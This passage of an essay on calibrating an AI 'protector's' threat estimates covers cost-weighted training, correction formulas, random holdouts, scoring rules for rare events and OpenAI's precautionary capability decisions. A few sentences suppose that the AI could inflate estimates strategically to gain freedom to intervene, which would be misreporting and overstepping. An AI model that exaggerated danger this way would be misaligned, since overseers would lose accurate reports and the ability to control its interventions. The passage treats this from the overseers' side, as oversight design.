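The benchmark also measures accuracy by comparing each belief with a known fact. This works for one of its examples, the US poverty rate in 2020. But a single possible attack either happens or doesn't, so the comparison can't show that an estimate of 40% was too high. Overseers would need a record of many such reports to see that only one in ten came true.

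Overseers could still adopt a precaution from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, which avoids prompts containing purported new evidence because these might change what the model believes. A test of a protector should likewise keep the evidence the same and change only what the protector can gain.

### Using the cost ratio once

The main remedy for honest overestimation is to keep the cost ratio out of the estimate and put it in the threshold:

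1. Engineers train the AI on cases in their natural proportions, using a proper scoring rule with equal weights.
2. They compare its estimates with the outcomes of cases that they kept out of training.
3. The overseers decide how bad a false alarm would be for each intervention, relative to a miss, and calculate a threshold from that.
4. The AI may intervene if its estimate exceeds the threshold.

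The engineers will inflate the estimates again if they later reward the AI for good decisions, with a 99-point penalty for each missed threat, and let that training alter its estimates. They should use only the scoring rule to retrain the part that estimates danger.

This is the ex post weighting that Autor and colleagues found to be at least as good for decisions as weighted training. They point out that research on AI fairness has similarly found that it is often better to train a predictor without constraints and adjust the decisions afterwards.

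One accurate estimate can also serve many decisions. The table uses invented point values. The penalty for a miss is always 99 points, but the penalty for a false alarm rises with the size of the intervention. The last column gives the equivalent threshold for an AI trained with a weight of 99.

| Intervention | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold for accurate estimates | Equivalent threshold for inflated estimates |
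|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a human to look again | 0.1 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Delay a DNA order | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Close a laboratory | 10 | 9% | 91% |
| Cut a region off from the internet | 50 | 34% | 98% |
| Shut down a national network | 99 | 50% | 99% |

At a 5% chance of danger, the AI could delay the order but not close the laboratory. If the overseers later decide that closing laboratories does more harm than they thought, they can raise the probability required for closure without retraining anything.

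### Reversing a known weight

Overseers who already have an AI with inflated estimates may not need to replace it. If they know the weight, they can reverse the formula:

corrected log-odds = reported log-odds − ln w

Correcting for a weight of 99 means dividing the odds by 99, which subtracts about 4.6 from the log-odds. A reported probability of 50% becomes 1%. The calculation doesn't use records of outcomes, so it works even if the AI's interventions have hidden all its false alarms.

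The correction is least reliable for the highest estimates. A report of 98% becomes 33%, 99% becomes 50%, and 99.9% becomes 91%. If the AI rounds to whole percentages, a reported 99% could correct to anything from 40% to 67%. Its overseers couldn't tell whether the threat was likely enough to justify shutting down a national network, so they need the unrounded figure.

When there are several categories, engineers should divide each probability by its own weight and rescale the results to sum to 100%. For the AI that gave 67% to an attack and about 17% each to a software fault and storm damage, the corrected probabilities are 2%, 49% and 49%. If the designers used different weights for severe and minor threats, the engineers also need to know which weight applied to each case.

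Reversing the formula can't restore anything that weighted training prevented the AI from learning. It is also accurate only if training shifted the estimates by the full ln w. In Andersen and colleagues' medical data, copying rare cases sometimes produced a much smaller shift, and subtracting the full ln w in those cases would make the estimates too low. Checking the corrected figures against outcomes is therefore worthwhile even when the weight is known.

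### Recalibrating when nobody knows the weight

If nobody knows the weight, overseers can estimate the error from past cases by fitting a straight line:

log-odds of the true probability = α × log-odds of the report + β

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) uses this model to describe how people judge images of white blood cells. Perfect calibration means an α of 1 and a β of 0. If α is below 1, the reports are too close to 0% and 100%. If β is negative, they are too high across the whole range.

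Weighted training at 99 to 1 should give an α of 1 and a β of −4.6. Friedman's national security officials were overconfident instead, and their results at 90% and 10% give an α of about 0.24 and a β of about −0.24. Moving every answer closer to 50% would help the officials, but it would raise most of the protector's estimates, which are already too high.

If α is 1, the overseers only need to find the amount to subtract so that the estimates sum to the number of real threats. In the running example, this lowers the sum from about 2,300 to 100. Selective labels make this harder because overseers can't count threats whose outcomes they never see.

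The protector's track record should determine which way to correct the estimate. Mandel and Tetlock criticize intelligence agencies for trying to reduce bias without first measuring its direction. They point out that Canadian analysts' forecasts improved when researchers moved the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent, because those analysts had been underconfident.

Overseers can also check whether the estimates for an event and its opposite sum to 100%. If an AI gives 60% to "this is an attack" and 60% to "this is not an attack", at least one estimate is wrong. Mandel and Tetlock describe a study in which analysts' probabilities became substantially more accurate after researchers adjusted them to obey rules of this kind and then averaged them across analysts. But an AI with weighted training could pass this check and still greatly overestimate danger, for example by giving 50% to each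 answer when the true chance of an attack is 1%.

### Leaving some cases alone

To find the false alarms that interventions hide, overseers have to stop the AI from intervening in some of the cases it flags. They can start with cases where a miss would do little harm. Suppose the AI flags 1,000 intrusions a year into small office networks that engineers can restore from backups within an hour. It estimates that each has a 50% chance of causing damage, but the true figure is 1%. The overseers choose 100 at random and keep the AI from intervening in them. If the AI's estimate were right, about 50 networks would need restoring, but only about one does.

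The choice has to be random because staff would otherwise tend to pick the cases that looked safest. The overseers should also hide their choice from the AI, in case its error is strategic.

The result may not carry over to severe threats. Suppose the designers used a weight of 9 for minor threats and 999 for severe ones. The overseers would find only the smaller weight from the office networks, and they might divide all the odds by 9. The estimate for a severe threat with a true probability of 1% would then fall from 91% only to 53%. Before relying on low-stakes cases, overseers should ask whether the designers trained the AI on both kinds of threat in the same way.

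### Separating probabilities from values

Human analysts have no training weight to subtract, so their employers need other remedies. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers call it "accountability ping-pong" when an agency shifts its warning threshold after each scandal without getting better at recognizing threats.

One proposal is for agencies to score analysts' probabilities by a rule that treats overprediction and underprediction alike. The agency can then show politicians how the scores change if one error matters more than the other, and let them choose the weights. Politicians who think even a 1% chance of a missed attack is intolerable can argue for that position in public, but they shouldn't press analysts to report more than 1%.

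Tetlock and Mellers expect politicians to resist. Few want to admit that they would tolerate any chance of missing a radiological attack on a city, but refusing to tolerate any chance of a miss means accepting any number of false alarms. A protector's overseers might be just as reluctant to publish a ratio of 99 to 1. But if they let the AI act on a 1% probability, they have chosen that ratio anyway.

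Some analysts may think that inflating the probability of a threat is justified if nothing else will produce the right policy, because underestimating an enemy does far more harm than overestimating one. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, call this the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. It has some force, because a minister may ignore a warning that puts the danger at 1%. But inflating an estimate for this reason is strategic inflation, and a minister who discovers it may discount the next warning too. It would be better for the minister to agree in advance to act on a 1% danger.

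Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could improve their accuracy scores by taking on more easy questions. A protector could likewise get an excellent average by screening thousands of obviously harmless cases, so overseers should score the cases near each threshold separately.

### Training people to judge probabilities

Friedman tested a much quicker remedy in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who hadn't read it. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. They would still have scored better by answering 50% every time, and Friedman couldn't test whether the improvement lasted.

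Friedman suggests that officials who think an outcome is unlikely should consider a probability closer to 40% than to 10%. This advice suits his survey questions, but it could harm a protector. An AI that gave 40% to threats with a 1% chance of being real would create the overestimation its overseers wanted to fix. People who screen for rare threats need training on them.

The evidence on training people to be better calibrated is mixed. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier studies in which neither outcome feedback nor proper scoring rules improved people's calibration. In its own experiment, 300 novices judged whether blood cells were cancerous. Only those who saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI became better calibrated, mainly by giving less extreme answers. But half the cells were cancerous, so moving towards 50% was safer than it would be when threats are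 rare.

Tetlock and Mellers are more hopeful, citing evidence that one round of feedback can substantially improve calibration. The two findings may be compatible, since telling people how often they are right when they are 90% sure is different from telling them the outcome of each case. The limits of scoring rules for people also don't apply directly to an AI, because engineers use the rule to adjust the model itself.

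### Reporting the best estimate and the worst case separately

A protector should give both a best estimate and an upper bound, each labeled so that other people repeat the label with the figure. For the less well-understood cyberattack described earlier, it would report expected damage of $10 billion and a 1% chance of more than $24 billion. Emergency planners could prepare for $24 billion in damage, while the permission rule would use only the $10 billion estimate. If the Joint Intelligence Committee had listed its best estimates and worst cases for Iraq's chemical weapons in separate columns, later readers would have been less likely to confuse them.

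Estimates should be stated as numbers, because people interpret words differently. Mandel and Tetlock recall that in 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues what the phrase meant to them, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A permission rule would allow four times as much impact at 80% as at 20%.

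### Two precautionary decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice announced a precaution without claiming to have established the danger. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and requires stronger safeguards at higher ones. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* announced that OpenAI would treat its new agent as High, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent met that definition. The test results were mixed. The agent answered four of ten very hard literature-search questions, while an earlier model had averaged 1.5. But it scored below the typical expert at correcting laboratory protocols, and outside experts found that its mistakes could set back someone with some experience by months. OpenAI noted that its tests may understate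 what a model can do, and that small improvements could add up to cross the threshold.

Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave Fortune (2025) the same explanation, saying the company had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence. OpenAI later used nearly the same wording for gpt-5-thinking.

The second case concerned GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the framework's Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model at this level could, for example, attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, but that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)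 reports that the company still slowed the model's development and paused the work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules.

On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had acted before it was convinced, and changed its stated belief only when it had more evidence. A protector could likewise report a 3% chance of an attack and recommend action because 3% is above the threshold for acting.

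OpenAI's wording still leaves out the probability, which a protector would need to report. "Cannot rule out" could mean 1% or 60%, and without a number, nobody can check later whether the company uses the phrase too often. The biology label could also lose its caveat as people repeat it, so that "treated as High" becomes "High". A vague estimate is more dangerous when it comes from a protector, because caution about a threat can give a protector more freedom, whereas OpenAI's caution restricted what it could do with its own models.

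### Scoring very rare events

Proper scoring rules always reward the true probability, but for very rare events the reward can be tiny. Suppose a threat has a one-in-a-million chance of being real and the AI reports 1 in 10,000, almost exactly the error that a weight of 99 would cause. The expected increase in its Brier score is

(0.0001 − 0.000001)² ≈ 10⁻⁸

An AI that reported the true probability would still have an expected score of about 10⁻⁶, because it can't know which threats are real. The hundredfold exaggeration makes that score only 1% worse, but it makes the allowance under the proportional rule 100 times too large. With k at 0.5 and a possible loss of $10 trillion, the AI would be allowed to cause $500 million of disruption instead of $5 million.

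The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to the exaggeration. An accurate AI would have an expected loss of about 0.000015 per case, and the exaggeration adds about 0.000094, more than six times as much. An AI that reports 0% for everything also gets an infinite logarithmic loss if any of the threats turns out to be real. Under the Brier score, reporting 0% for a one-in-a-million threat adds only 10⁻¹² to the expected loss. Engineers who train a protector on very rare threats should therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

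But no scoring rule can make up for missing evidence. If the danger really were 1 in 10,000, as the AI estimates, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no real threats in 30,000 cases. Overseers would need about 30,000 uneventful cases, with no intervention in any of them, to reject the estimate with reasonable confidence. If the estimate were for a global catastrophe in any given year, they would need about 30,000 years without one. A single unlucky event can also mislead them, because under the logarithmic score it would cancel the advantage the accurate AI had built up over about 46,500 uneventful cases.

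A good overall score may also be little evidence of skill. Tetlock and Mellers point out that anyone can be right about summer rain in Phoenix by always predicting none. They also warn that forecasters may get better at predicting rare events by becoming less accurate about ordinary ones, and recommend measuring accuracy for each separately.

Overseers can learn more from precursors, the steps that have to happen before a catastrophe. Suppose a certain kind of DNA order has a 1% chance of coming from someone who intends harm, such a person has a 1% chance of making a working pathogen, and the pathogen has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that an order leads to catastrophe is then one in a million. If the AI put each step at 4.6%, it would report about 1 in 10,000. Its error on the first step would be easy to find, because 300 orders should include about three malicious customers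 rather than the 14 its estimate implies.

The later steps are harder to check. Finding 300 malicious customers would take about 30,000 orders, and only about three of those customers would make a pathogen. Researchers could get some of the missing data by testing how often volunteers succeed with a harmless organism. They would still have to judge how closely the volunteers resembled real attackers.

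A reference class, a group of similar past cases, can also help. If none of 5,000 earlier pneumonia clusters was an attack, the rate is probably below 0.06%. That is an upper bound, so a permission rule shouldn't use it as the best estimate. The estimate also depends on which class is chosen. Suppose instead that one of the 20 clusters near a particular kind of laboratory had been an attack. That narrower class would suggest a rate of 5%, based on a single event. Overseers should choose the class before they see a new case, or they may pick one that supports the answer they expect.

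Some threats have no good reference class. Tetlock and Mellers ask what base rate anyone could have used in 1991 for the break-up of a multiethnic empire like the Soviet Union. An AI assessing the threat from a new kind of weapon would have the same difficulty, and its overseers should expect that its estimate could be too high or too low.

For the rarest threats, designing the protector well therefore matters more than checking its results. If the engineers know they used a weight of 99, they can correct an estimate of 1 in 10,000 back to 1 in a million without waiting for a catastrophe.

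### Whether the correction would cause misses

Lowering the estimates can let real threats through. Correcting the AI that counted the designers' 99-to-1 ratio twice would make it miss 16 threats that it used to catch. But each of those catches came with more than 450 extra false alarms, and the ratio justifies accepting at most 99.

Correcting inflated estimates is more dangerous than leaving them alone if the overseers forget to lower the threshold too. Suppose the AI has inflated estimates and a threshold of 50%. Both are too high, so the errors cancel and it catches 84 threats. If the overseers correct the estimates but leave the threshold at 50%, it will catch only 10. They have to lower the threshold to 1% at the same time.

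Overseers can also correct too much. With a 1% threshold, an AI whose odds are ten times too low catches only 44 threats and gets about 5,700 penalty points, the same total as an AI whose odds are ten times too high. So in this case, overseers have no reason to leave the estimates inflated just to be safe.

Telling the AI to stop exaggerating threats could cause this overcorrection, just as Mandel and Tetlock suspect that warnings about overconfidence make analysts underconfident. The instruction doesn't specify how far the AI should adjust its estimates.

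Overseers who are unsure of the correction could introduce it in stages. They could first apply the corrected estimates to the largest interventions, where false alarms do the most harm, and keep using the old estimates to decide when to ask a human to look again. They could then count the real threats these reviews found among cases that the corrected estimates put below the threshold, and compare that count with the number the corrected estimates predicted. In the running example, the estimates for the cases below the threshold should sum to about 16, so if far more than 16 turned out to be real, the correction would have gone too far.
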